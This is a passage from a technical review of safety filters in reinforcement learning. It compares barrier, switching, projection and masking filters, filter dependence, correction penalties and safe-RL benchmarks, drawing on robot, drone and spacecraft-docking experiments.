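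When the robot was pushed at the start, FAITH kept it safe in 85.5 percent of episodes and the safest barrier filter did so in 84.5 percent, but FAITH's return was 80, compared with 115.5 for the barrier filter. FAITH had learned to make the robot fall away from the protected area when the robot could not both keep its balance and stay out. The reward includes balance but not the protected area, so the lower return is partly due to the constraint. It is unknown how much is due to errors in the filter, because nobody can compute the best safe return for a humanoid.

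### Playing against an opponent

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the theorem to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A filter might lower the return more in such games, because an opponent can exploit a cautious robot. In an *equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. They prove that an equilibrium of the game with ideal filters is also an equilibrium of the original game if both players must be safe. If a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, it could make the same gain in the filtered game, because the filter would pass that policy's actions unchanged. The filtered game would then not have been in equilibrium. The guarantee does not cover unsafe opponents, which may have options that a safe player lacks.

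They tested the idea with simulated four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 m field. In the symmetric game, each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and in the second game one robot attacks and the other defends. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail, then trains both players with the filter active, using a version of PPO. They also trained players with four other methods without a filter, then tested each with and without S2C's filter. The table shows average win rates in percent over five training runs.

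| Method | Symmetric game: no filter / filter added | Attack and defense: no filter / filter added |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 / 51.3 | 68.1 / 46.0 |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8 / 53.5 | 51.4 / 41.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 / 40.5 | 22.3 / 30.6 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 37.2 / 44.6 | 63.0 / 49.5 |
| S2C, trained behind the filter | 76.5 | 77.5 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter afterwards made the other four methods 3 to 22 percentage points safer but hardly helped them win. In the attack and defense game, three of the four won less often with it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filter repeatedly interrupting policies that keep proposing unsafe actions.

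S2C was also the hardest to exploit in the symmetric game. Its strongest opponent's win rate against it was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other methods. The opponents included unfiltered agents, which the theorem does not cover. The learned filter was far from ideal, though, since S2C broke a safety rule in 10 percent of its symmetric games.

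On a real robot facing a human, S2C succeeded in 7 of 10 attacks and 7 of 10 defenses. The best of the other methods, which played without a filter, succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defenses. With only ten trials in each role, that difference could easily be due to chance.

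## Whether the policy comes to depend on the filter

Wu and colleagues tested S2C only with its filter switched on, so their results don't show how the policy would perform without it. It might perform badly, because training with a filter does little to make a policy safe on its own.

A policy shows *filter dependence* if it is safe or successful only while the filter stays on. One cause is action aliasing, which lets unsafe proposals receive the same reward as safe ones. Another is that the filter keeps the agent out of dangerous states during training, so the agent never practices recovering from them.

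One can test for dependence by freezing the trained policy and comparing runs with the filter on and off. The test has to count successes and violations separately, because a policy without the filter can still succeed at its task while breaking the safety limits. A small difference between the runs doesn't prove independence, since a policy that fails with the filter may fail just as often without it.

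### The ablation study

Much of the evidence on PPO comes from an ablation study by Hamilton and colleagues, who ran this test on 880 agents. An ablation study adds or removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright for 200 steps. The other was docking, in two and three dimensions, where a small spacecraft has to reach another slowly, under a speed limit that tightens as it approaches.

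For docking they used four filters: a switching filter and a projection filter, each with an explicit and an implicit safe set. The pendulum had only an implicit switching filter. They compared five ways of training:

- no filter and no penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for violations (docking only, because a violation ended the episode on the pendulum)
- the filter alone
- the filter with a fixed correction penalty for each intervention
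- the filter alone, but with the executed action recorded in place of the proposed one

The experiments included ten PPO agents and ten SAC agents for every combination of task, filter and training method, with a different random seed for each of the ten. The PPO agents trained for 400,000 steps on the pendulum and about a million on docking, with the same settings for every training method. Each finished agent then ran 100 test episodes, both with and without the filter.

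On the pendulum, PPO agents trained with the filter alone stayed within the limit for all 200 steps of every test episode, whether or not the filter was on during testing. Their average return was 987.8 with it and 987.6 without it, out of a possible 1,000, and the filter never intervened. But agents trained without a filter did equally well. The reward is highest when the rod is upright, far from the limit, so a good policy doesn't need the filter, and the task can hardly show whether a policy has come to depend on it.

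Recording the executed action did make agents depend on the filter in the pendulum task, as one would expect from the bias it introduces into PPO's updates. These agents lasted all 200 steps with the filter on, with an average of 28 interventions, but only 65 steps on average with it off.

### Docking with the filter on and off

The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which PPO agents docked successfully, first with the filter on and then with it off. Agents in the first two columns trained without a filter and were exposed to it only in the tests.

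| Task and filter | No filter, no penalty | No filter, violation penalty | Filter alone | Filter, correction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit switching | 60 / 47 | 67 / 68 | 85 / 83 | 88 / 89 |
| 2D, implicit switching | 73 / 27 | 91 / 93 | 92 / 34 | 73 / 46 |
| 2D, explicit projection | 61 / 37 | 68 / 69 | 96 / 23 | 93 / 80 |
| 2D, implicit projection | 49 / 20 | 78 / 76 | 96 / 19 | 95 / 77 |
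| 3D, explicit switching | 28 / 23 | 90 / 89 | 60 / 55 | 94 / 93 |
| 3D, implicit switching | 35 / 27 | 81 / 79 | 50 / 44 | 89 / 92 |
| 3D, explicit projection | 44 / 28 | 88 / 89 | 68 / 54 | 89 / 89 |
| 3D, implicit projection | 3 / 26 | 3 / 80 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

In two dimensions, agents trained with the implicit switching filter alone docked in 92 percent of episodes with the filter on and 34 percent with it off. The drop was larger with the projection filters. In three dimensions, for three of the four filter types, agents trained with a correction penalty docked in about 90 percent of episodes whether the filter was on or off.

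The implicit projection filter in three dimensions appears to have been broken. It intervened at practically every step, even on agents that docked 80 percent of the time without it. With the filter on, agents from all three filtered training methods also had the same average return to four decimal places, so the actions they proposed evidently had no effect on the flight. They could not have learned anything from training with it, so the zeros in that row are not evidence that they came to depend on the filter.

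The table leaves out the agents that recorded the executed action. With the explicit switching filter in two dimensions, they never docked, whether the filter was on or off. With the other filters, they docked at most 3 percent of the time.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter, and that chance determines which ones do. They infer this partly from large standard deviations, such as 47 points around a mean success rate of 34 percent. But any yes-or-no outcome that averages 34 percent has that standard deviation, whether every agent docks about a third of the time or a third of the agents always dock and the rest never do. The success figures therefore can't show whether agents differ.

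### Docking successfully at an illegal speed

In two dimensions, agents trained with the explicit switching filter alone depended on it for safety, though hardly for success. Their success rate was 85 percent with the filter and 83 percent without it, but success only requires arriving slowly enough at the end. With the filter off, these agents broke the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. Their returns imply that they were about 0.3 m/s too fast on those steps, where the limit is never much above 0.5 m/s.

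Agents trained with a correction penalty behind the same filter exceeded the limit on about 1 of 703 steps. The penalty was less effective with the projection filters. In two dimensions, agents trained that way still docked in nearly 80 percent of episodes without the filter, but were speeding about 40 percent of the time.

### Does the filter cause the dependence?

Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty do worse when the filter is turned off, and the drop is similar to that of agents trained with a filter. With the implicit switching filter in two dimensions, the agents trained with neither docked in 73 percent of episodes with the filter on and 27 percent with it off. Hamilton and colleagues write that only agents trained with a filter can become dependent on it, so dependence cannot explain this drop. These agents docked less often because they were reckless and the filter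 was no longer slowing them down.

A more informative comparison is between these agents and the filter-alone agents with the filter off for both. The filter-alone agents did better in five of the eight rows, about the same in one and worse in two, including the row with the broken filter. So training behind a filter usually didn't make the policy worse at docking without it. The gap between performance with and without the filter widened because training made the policy better at docking with the filter on.

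A penalty seems to matter more than a filter for teaching the policy to respect the speed limit. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations docked in 68 to 93 percent of episodes with the filter off, and broke the limit on only about one step per episode. If crashes in the simulator do no harm and the filter will not be used at deployment, these results give little reason to train with one. Hamilton and colleagues similarly recommend the violation penalty in general, and the filter with a correction penalty when exploration itself has to be safe.

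### Why the penalty sometimes failed

The correction penalty did not work in every case. With the implicit switching filter in two dimensions, penalized agents still docked in only 46 percent of episodes when the filter was off. When it was on, they needed 108 interventions per episode, not many fewer than the 137 for agents trained with the filter alone. With the explicit switching filter, the penalty reduced interventions from 242 per episode to about 1.

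The small size of the penalty is a likely reason. Each intervention deducted 0.001 points and a successful docking earned 1, so 137 interventions deducted only 0.14 points. But penalized agents also lost at least 0.1 points for every step over the speed limit, and this deduction probably caused most of the effect seen with the explicit filter.

The returns may explain this. With the explicit filter on, filter-alone agents had an average return of −22.5, about what they would get if nearly all of the 242 steps with an intervention also counted as over the limit. The filter apparently held the craft slightly over the limit, so a penalized agent that relied on it would have lost about 24 points per episode. The implicit filter kept the craft below the limit, so an agent could rely on it with almost no penalty.

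If this explanation is right, the explicit filter produced agents that did not depend on it partly because it enforced the limit slightly less well. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalty, and they leave that question to future work.

### The case for switching filters

Hamilton and colleagues prefer the explicit switching filter for training. During training, they tested penalized docking agents with the filter turned off. The agents trained with projection filters began to dock successfully earlier, but those trained with switching filters generally reached a high return sooner.

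They attribute this to when the filters act. A switching filter acts only at the last moment, so the agent explores more on its own and collects more varied data, which can help the critic learn better value estimates. A projection filter starts correcting earlier, which restricts exploration and may fill the data with near-duplicates.

The filters do differ in when they intervene. Agents trained with a violation penalty and no filter were nearly always under the speed limit, yet in two dimensions the explicit projection filter intervened on an average of 135 steps in each of their episodes, compared with one step for the explicit switching filter. The rest of the explanation is conjecture, since the study does not measure how varied the data were or how accurate the critic was.

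Raising a barrier filter's rate $\kappa$ makes it act later, so the comparison may reflect the settings of these particular filters more than the difference between switching and projecting. Switching filters cause more action aliasing, which would favor projection.

Chance makes filter types even harder to compare. In two dimensions, the agents trained with a violation penalty and no filter form four separate groups of ten, which had success rates of 68, 69, 76 and 93 percent with the filter off. No filter affected their training, so chance alone can produce a spread of 25 points unless the groups differed in some other way. The penalized agents' success rates of 89 percent with explicit switching and 80 percent with explicit projection are therefore not clearly different.

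The difference in speeding is too large for that. Speeding occurred in about one step per episode with the explicit switching filter and in around 150 with each of the other three. But the implicit switching filter was one of those three and had the lowest success rate of all, so the evidence supports the explicit switching filter, not switching filters in general.

### How large a penalty does it take?

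Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the size of the correction penalty. They trained PPO to fly a small simulated quadrotor around a figure eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5 percent smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed it perfectly would have exceeded them.

The filter was a predictive safety filter, and the penalty was the squared correction times a weight. Filtered episodes started only from states in which the filter could find a safe plan. The comparison agents trained without the filter, some with a penalty for violations and some without. Each setting had five agents, which were tested from 100 starting states. The table shows average returns, out of a possible 250.

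| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 1, the agents had the highest return of all with the filter on but were nearly useless without it. Raising the weight to 10 lowered the filtered return by only 1.6 percent, and the average return no longer fell when the filter was off. Returns varied much more without the filter, however, with a standard deviation of 50 compared with 14, so some unfiltered flights probably still went badly.

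Agents with equal returns were not equally safe. Every group broke the constraints when flying without the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations, and no group broke them with the filter on. The agents trained without a filter had higher returns when they flew without one, presumably because they could follow the figure outside the limits.

The filter also made training safer, and agents learned more per step. With a penalty weight of 1, agents violated constraints on 0.22 percent of training steps, compared with 83 percent for agents trained with neither filter nor penalty. The remaining violations came from slack in the filter's constraints. Agents trained with the filter and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 than those trained the standard way. But with all the changes together, each step took five times as long to compute, so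 reaching that return would take about twice the computing time. In a more detailed, slower simulator, the filter added only about 14 percent to the time per step.

A real drone then flew a longer course, five times per setting, with a maximum possible return of 375. Agents trained with the filter and a weight of 1 averaged 316, compared with 312 for those trained with a violation penalty alone and 264 for those trained with neither. The penalty alone therefore accounted for most of the gain on hardware.

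### Training with a filter in order to remove it

A filter is sometimes impractical on the finished robot. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained humanoid robots using PPO with a barrier filter, then deployed them without the filter. They argue that noisy state estimates and limited onboard computing make a filter hard to run on a real humanoid.

Their method adds a safety term to the reward that depends on the proposed action $a$ and the filtered one $\phi(s,a)$:

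$$r_{\text{safe}} = \min\left(\dot h + \kappa h,\; 0\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{\|a - \phi(s,a)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the barrier would change under the proposed action. The first part is how far the proposed action falls short of the barrier condition. The rest is zero if the filter does not change the proposed action, and approaches −1 as the correction grows.

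Suppose the speed-controlled robot is 2 m from the wall and proposes 1.6 m/s, while the filter allows 1.0. The proposal misses the condition by 0.6, which contributes −0.6. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the correction of 0.6 adds −0.76, for a total of −1.36. In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiplied this term by 100, while a step at full speed toward the goal earned 20. Relying on the filter therefore carried a large penalty, unlike in the docking experiments.

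In the navigation task, a point robot set its velocity directly and had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows success rates in percent over 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety reward | not reported | 51.4 |
| Filter alone | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Safety reward alone | not reported | 91.9 |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |

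When the filter was removed, agents trained with the filter alone did worse than agents that had never had one. This is clearer evidence than the docking study's that filtered training can harm the policy itself, although the published rates don't include the spread across training runs.

Adding the safety reward removed most of the dependence. But the safety reward alone did almost as well as the filter and safety reward together, and a difference of 0.8 points over 1,000 environments could easily be chance. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, training with both gave 91.7 percent without a filter and training with the safety reward alone gave 87.6 percent, so training with the filter may help more in noisy conditions. The filter also prevented collisions during training and sped up learning.

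Removing the filter still had a cost. The failure rate of the agents trained with both rose from 1.0 to 7.3 percent.

For the humanoid, a Unitree G1, Yang and colleagues trained policies in simulation to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. The barrier for obstacle avoidance was the robot's distance to a cylindrical obstacle. For stair climbing, it was the distance between the swinging foot and the next stair riser, to stop the robot from catching its toe. The real robot avoided obstacles even when its operator's velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, while a policy trained without the filter and safety reward stumbled on them.

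These demonstrations came without success rates, so they show that the transfer can work but not how reliably. The stairs also show an advantage of filtering only in simulation. The robot had no terrain sensor and climbed by sensing its own movements. A filter on the robot would have needed the position of the next riser, which only the simulator could supply.

A policy can't always make up for missing information this way. In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained the same type of humanoid to dodge balls seen through a camera on its head. One version of the barrier worked best when the robot had the ball's exact state, but did worse with a fixed camera when the barrier only guided training. Performance recovered when the camera could follow the ball, or when a filter with access to the ball's true state ran during the test. The simpler version they put on the real robot dodged 95 percent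 of throws.

### If the filter always stays on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may come to depend on the filter, but argue that this isn't a problem as long as the filter is also on at deployment. Wu and colleagues say it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to work with it. Deployed humanoids may already have a filter, and *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) considers how to adapt a pretrained controller to one.

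This argument is sound as far as performance goes. The theorem of Oh and colleagues concerns the return of the policy and the filter together, and that return does not depend on whether the policy would be safe alone. Requiring the policy to be safe without the filter could even lower the return, as the quadrotor results show for the largest penalty. Certification with fresh episodes also tests the policy and the filter together.

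The argument is weaker on safety because it assumes that the filter never fails. Suppose a computing delay disables the filter on one step in a thousand, at random. The docking agents that needed 137 interventions per episode would then execute an unsafe action about once every seven episodes. The penalized agents that needed about one intervention per episode would do so roughly once every 900 episodes. A single unsafe action might not cause a crash, but a longer outage would be far more dangerous for the first group.

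Dependence also makes errors in the filter's measurements more dangerous. Suppose the speed-controlled robot's sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 20 cm. A policy that always proposes full speed toward the wall relies on the filter to slow the robot down, and with $\kappa = 0.5$ the robot hits the wall at 0.1 m/s. With the same filter and faulty sensor, a policy that has learned to stop half a meter from the wall stops 30 cm from it.

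A correction penalty can provide that room, and on the quadrotor it reduced performance only slightly. The loss is larger when the best route runs along the edge of the safe set, as in the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues.

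## What the benchmarks measure

How much a filter or a correction penalty reduces performance depends on the task, and many researchers take their tasks from a few public test suites. A suite supplies the simulated machines, the rewards and the rules for counting violations. The choice of suite also limits which filters researchers can test, because most filters need equations of motion, which some suites don't supply.

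### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of tasks in which a robot moves around a cluttered floor. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes three robots (a simple vehicle that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot) and three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing the right button, and pushing a box to a goal). Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no dangers, level 1 has some, and level 2 has more, so 18 of the 27 environments have constraints. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

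The benchmarks assign a cost of 1 to each time step with an unsafe interaction, such as being inside a hazard, which is a circle on the floor that the robot can drive across. In the published experiments, an agent passes if its expected total cost per episode stays within a limit. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent could spend 25 steps of every episode inside hazards and still pass.

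Ray and colleagues measure an agent's return, its cost per episode and its *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate matters most for filters because it includes every accident during training. But *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Such comparisons leave out a filter's main advantage, which is safety from the first step of training.

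The ranking rule doesn't favor filters either. If two agents both meet the budget, one ranks higher only if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. Suppose a filtered agent never enters a hazard and earns a return of 18, while a Lagrangian agent earns 20 but is inside hazards for 20 steps of each episode. Neither ranks higher, although only the filtered agent would be acceptable if the hazard were a stairwell.

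Ray and colleagues also warn that methods that project actions can be sensitive to how the suite scales those actions. For example, if a policy proposes (1, 1) for two motors whose values may add up to at most 1, the closest safe action is (0.5, 0.5). If the second motor's command were measured in units twice as large, the closest safe action would be (0.8, 0.2) in the old units. The robot would then behave differently under the same safety constraint.

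In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after the software that connected it to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates. They added a race car, an ant-like robot, tasks with several agents, tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, and running tasks with a speed limit. They tested 16 algorithms on 54 environments. They still formulate safety as a limit on expected cost. Their library includes "projection-based" algorithms, but these are not safety filters because they project the updated policy rather than each action.

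### Suites that supply the equations

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* so that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. It has a cart-pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The controller has to hold the machine still or make it follow a path. Unlike Safety Gym, the suite provides the equations of motion and the constraints as formulas that a program can read and differentiate.

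The drone that moves only up and down is much like the braking car, since its state is a height and a speed, and its thrust sets its acceleration. The suite includes a barrier filter, a predictive filter and the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. It can also add sensor noise, outside forces or errors in the machine's assumed mass.

Yuan and colleagues report the fraction of time a controller spends violating safety constraints. On the cart-pole, a barrier filter with a learned correction needed far fewer training examples than PPO with a safety layer to reduce this fraction, though both eventually reached similar levels. The barrier filter started from an approximate model and the safety layer did not, which may explain much of the difference.

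The Air Force Research Laboratory's suite covers spacecraft and aircraft. In *SafeRL*, Cunningham, McCarroll and colleagues provide the docking task and a *rejoin* task, in which a wingman must enter a region near a lead aircraft and stay there. Both tasks come in two and three dimensions, and the library supports run time assurance.

According to the documentation, agents do not currently learn to complete docking in three dimensions. Yet Hamilton and colleagues trained PPO agents, some of which docked in about 90 percent of episodes, using reward values from an early stage of the suite's development that differ from the published ones. The different rewards may not fully explain the discrepancy, but they show that two studies of "3D docking" may involve different tasks.

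### How the suite limits the choice of filter

An exact barrier filter for Safety Gym's car would require equations for its wheels and their contact with the floor, and a safe set proven to be control invariant. Most researchers instead learn a filter from experience or, like Oh and colleagues, test each action by running a fallback policy in the simulator. Testing actions this way relies on a perfect model of the car, which nobody has for a real one.

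Exact filters tend to appear in studies of small systems such as pendulums and drones, while budget methods are usually tested on Safety Gym's robots. Few experiments compare the two directly. The choice of environment depends partly on which ones come with a filter. Hamilton and colleagues used the pendulum and docking because they knew of no other environments that did.

### Replacing, projecting or masking

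Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of keeping an agent's actions safe. When the agent proposed an unsafe action, replacement substituted a random safe action or one from a backup controller, while projection substituted the safe action closest to the proposed one. Masking rescaled every proposed action into a box of safe actions.

The tasks were balancing a pendulum and holding a drone still in a vertical plane. The learning algorithms were TD3, SAC, PPO with either continuous or discrete actions, and DQN, which also uses discrete actions. Each configuration had ten runs. All three methods used the same control invariant safe set, so none benefited from a less cautious set.

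Every protected agent stayed safe, while the unprotected agents were still violating constraints after their performance had leveled off. On the drone, random replacement earned a higher average reward across the five algorithms than projection or masking, and it needed far fewer interventions than projection. The methods differed little on the pendulum. TD3, for example, finished with an average reward between −0.07 and −0.09 with every version of replacement and projection, and −0.07 without a filter.

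Krasowski and colleagues attribute projection's weaker results to its choice of the safe action nearest the agent's proposal. That action usually lies on the edge of the set of safe actions, and executing it often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, there may be almost none, and small numerical errors can then make the optimization problem unsolvable.

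The braking car shows how this happens. At 10 m from the wall and 6 m/s, any braking between about 1.3 and 2 m/s² is safe. If the policy proposes coasting, projection changes this to braking at 1.3 m/s², which puts the car on the boundary of the safe set half a second later, where the only safe action is full braking. Random replacement would give braking of 1.65 m/s² on average, after which any braking from about 1.6 to 2 m/s² would be safe.

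This problem is specific to projecting onto the edge of the safe set. A barrier filter with a decay rate $\eta$ below 1 starts correcting earlier and leaves some margin, so the experiment does not show that replacement beats barrier filters. The tasks probably also favored replacement. In both, the target lies well inside the safe set, so an action that moves the system away from the boundary often also moves it toward the target.

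Later results make the ranking less clear:

- *Penalties.* Projection without a penalty did much worse than replacement without one, but a fixed penalty for interventions improved both. Markgraf and colleagues later traced much of projection's difficulty to action aliasing, which penalties can reduce. Replacement's lead may therefore be partly a result of training without a penalty.
- *Better masks.* Krasowski and colleagues could only mask with boxes. Stolz and colleagues found that their own drone task often had no usable box of safe actions. With more flexible shapes, masking matched or beat random replacement, though they did not test projection.
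- *Backup controllers.* Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues in which replacing unsafe actions with a backup's action worked better than replacing them with random safe ones. In their own experiments, a backup controller with a penalty was among the best methods.

Replacement is still a sensible first choice for a stabilization task, especially if a backup controller already exists. The evidence for it is much weaker on tasks where the best route runs along the boundary, and Krasowski and colleagues call for comparisons on harder benchmarks.

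### How comparisons go wrong

When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published results with the original code, they found that many comparisons unfairly favored the safe method. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They describe four faults in the comparisons.

Some studies start the filtered agent only in states from which it can stay safe, but start the unfiltered agent anywhere. Suppose the braking car starts at a random distance of up to 20 m from the wall and a random speed of up to 8 m/s. In 27 percent of these states, it is already too late to stop. An unfiltered agent that can start in any of them will crash in at least 27 percent of episodes, however well it drives. A filtered agent that starts only in the other states may never crash. Both agents should have the same starting states, or the study should report the effect of the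 starting states separately.

If the simulation continues after a crash, the unfiltered agent also has to learn how to recover. For example, an agent balancing a pendulum has to learn to swing it back up after it falls, which a filtered agent never needs to do. Hamilton and colleagues recommend ending the episode after a failure that would be final in reality, such as a crash, but not after one that the agent can correct, such as speeding.

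If episodes end when the agent fails and the reward is negative at every step, the agent can increase its return by failing quickly. To prevent this, Hamilton and colleagues added 5 points per step to the pendulum's reward, which made most rewards positive. Their pendulum had the same limits and starting states as the one on which Cheng and colleagues had found a large benefit from filtering. With early termination and the new reward, unfiltered PPO and SAC agents both learned to balance it for the full 200 steps. This is not a replication, because most of the learning algorithms also differed, but it suggests that part of the original benefit came from the rules of the task.

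Ending the episode can also handicap the unfiltered agent, as it did with PPO on the walking robot of Stolz and colleagues, where every violation of the power limit ended the episode. Without the limit, unfiltered PPO did slightly better than the best mask, though almost all its actions would have broken the limit.

Learning algorithms are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. If researchers tune these settings for the safe method and leave the other method at its defaults, the comparison partly measures the effect of the tuning.

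The study by Hamilton and colleagues has a version of this problem. They conclude that PPO benefits more from a filter than SAC does, but they note that the designers of the docking task chose its rewards with PPO in mind, which helps explain why SAC struggled. An agent that can hardly dock under any conditions can't show much benefit from a filter. With the explicit switching filter in two dimensions, SAC agents trained with the filter alone docked in 4 percent of test episodes, compared with 85 percent for PPO.

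Testing with too few random seeds can miss training failures. The seed sets the network's initial parameters and the actions the agent tries, and it can determine whether training succeeds. When Stolz and colleagues trained PPO without a filter on the two-dimensional drone, three of ten runs failed to converge. Three runs picked at random from those ten would have had a 29 percent chance of including no failures, and five runs would have had an 8 percent chance. Hamilton and colleagues recommend at least five seeds and used ten.

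### What a study should report

Violations during training and deployment should be counted separately, because a filter can prevent accidents during training without making the final policy any safer, and a penalty can make the final policy safer without preventing accidents during training. The count should also separate the constraints that the filter enforces from those it doesn't, as Kushwaha and Biron do. Otherwise a filter may be blamed for violating constraints it wasn't designed to enforce.

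Interventions show how much the policy relies on the filter, but their definition has to suit the method. For replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues report the share of steps in which the filter changes the action. Masking changes nearly every action by design, so for masking they report the average size of the safe action set relative to its size at the target. This figure can't be compared directly with the share of changed actions.

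Correction size is how far the filter changes an agent's proposed action, and it can differ widely between agents that trigger the filter equally often. In two-dimensional docking with the explicit switching filter, the average correction was 0.9 for agents that trained with the filter alone and 12.8 for agents that recorded the executed action. Each of the two thrusts ranges from −1 to 1, so two valid actions can differ by at most about 2.8. The agents that recorded the executed action must therefore have been proposing thrusts far beyond what the spacecraft could deliver, and counting interventions alone would not reveal this.

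Comparing an agent's return with the filter on and off shows whether the agent depends on the filter. The test is also useful for agents trained without a filter, because adding one at deployment may give most of a filter's benefit. Kushwaha and Biron tested 120 policies from other training methods, of which 78 passed the certification test without the filter and 114 passed with it.

Researchers should state whether the returns they publish include penalties. Krasowski and colleagues leave the correction penalty out of their reward curves, which makes task performance easier to compare. Hamilton and colleagues include the safety penalties in all their test returns, even for agents trained without them. A low return in their tables can therefore mean an agent docked successfully but flew too fast.

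A method that learns in fewer steps may still take more computing time if each step is slow. A simple method can also be slow. On the walking robot, random replacement took 2.5 times as long as PPO alone, while the fastest mask took 1.6 times as long. If the filter has to be learned, the report should also include the time, data and accidents that learning it required.

### Which algorithms the evidence comes from

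The table lists the main studies that trained agents with a filter or mask and used at least five runs per setting.

| Study | Learning algorithm | Filter or mask | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues | DDPG | Learned projection | Ball, spaceship | 10 |
| Hamilton and colleagues | PPO, SAC | Switching, projection | Pendulum, docking | 10 |
| Krasowski and colleagues | PPO, SAC, TD3, DQN | Replacement, projection, masking | Pendulum, drone | 10 |
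| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | PPO | Predictive | Drone | 5 |
| Stolz and colleagues | PPO | Masking, random replacement | Navigation, drones, walking robot | 10 |
| Markgraf and colleagues | A2C, TD3 | Projection | Pendulum, drone, navigation, energy | 7 |
| Oh and colleagues | SAC | Rollout-based, value-based | Car in Safety Gymnasium | 5 |
| Kushwaha and Biron | SAC, PPO | Projection with a learned model | Cart-pole, drones, navigation, running robots | 5 |
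| Cao and colleagues | SAC | Blending, switching | Drone, walking robot, blood sugar and others | 5 |
| Wu and colleagues | PPO | Learned filter | Games between four-legged robots | 5 |

PPO appears in six of the ten studies, SAC in five, TD3 in two, and A2C and DDPG in one each. The evidence for different claims comes from different algorithms. Most of the evidence on filter dependence comes from PPO, including the humanoid experiments of Yang and colleagues. The detailed work on action aliasing used A2C and TD3, and the runs that stalled completely used SAC. A2C is similar to PPO, but PPO's clipping and repeated passes over each batch could change how much aliasing matters.

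The tasks are less varied than they appear in the table. Six of the ten studies use drones, often with the goal of hovering at a point well inside the safe set. Only one study includes docking. Hamilton and colleagues trained 400 PPO agents on it, but all had the same reward for the task itself and the same PPO settings.

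## Why spacecraft docking is harder to learn than balancing a pendulum

The PPO agents trained by Hamilton and colleagues usually mastered the pendulum, but their success at docking varied widely, even though docking looks easier. A spacecraft can coast safely for minutes, while an upright pendulum falls over in about a second if the motor stops. We can work out from the published constants that much of docking's difficulty comes from the reward.

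### The docking task

The agent flies a 12 kg spacecraft, the *deputy*, toward a passive one, the *chief*, which circles the Earth. For two craft this close together, the *Clohessy-Wiltshire equations* approximate the relative motion well:

$$\ddot x = 3n^2x + 2n\dot y + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot y = -2n\dot x + \frac{F_y}{m}, \qquad \ddot z = -n^2z + \frac{F_z}{m}$$

The chief is at the origin. The $x$ axis points away from the Earth, $y$ along the chief's path, and $z$ out of the plane of the orbit. The agent chooses the three thrusts $F$, each between −1 and 1 newton. The constant $n$ is 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. The two-dimensional version of the task leaves out $z$.

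The terms with $n$ make this motion different from flight in empty space. A deputy at rest 150 m above the chief accelerates away from it at about 0.0005 m/s² and moves about 30 m farther away in six minutes. A deputy moving at 0.5 m/s within the orbital plane also accelerates sideways at 0.001 m/s².

Each episode starts with the deputy at rest, 100 to 150 m from the chief, and allows up to 1,000 decisions, one per second. The deputy docks if it comes within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. If it arrives any faster, it crashes. On the way it must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance $d$:

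$$v \le 0.2 + 2n\,d$$

The speed limit is 0.51 m/s at 150 m and 0.41 m/s at 100 m. Its slope comes from orbital mechanics. Dunlap and colleagues describe ellipses on which a craft can circle the chief without using fuel. On an ellipse in the orbital plane, the craft's speed never exceeds $2n$ times its distance from the chief, so a craft that stays on one always obeys the limit.

| Event | Reward |
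|---|---|
| Docking | +1 |
| Crash | −1 |
| More than 200 m from the chief | −1 |
| Too much time or control effort | −1 |
| Each metre closer to the chief | +0.0125 |
| Each intervention by the filter | −0.001 |
| Each step over the speed limit | −0.1, and a further −0.1 per m/s of excess |

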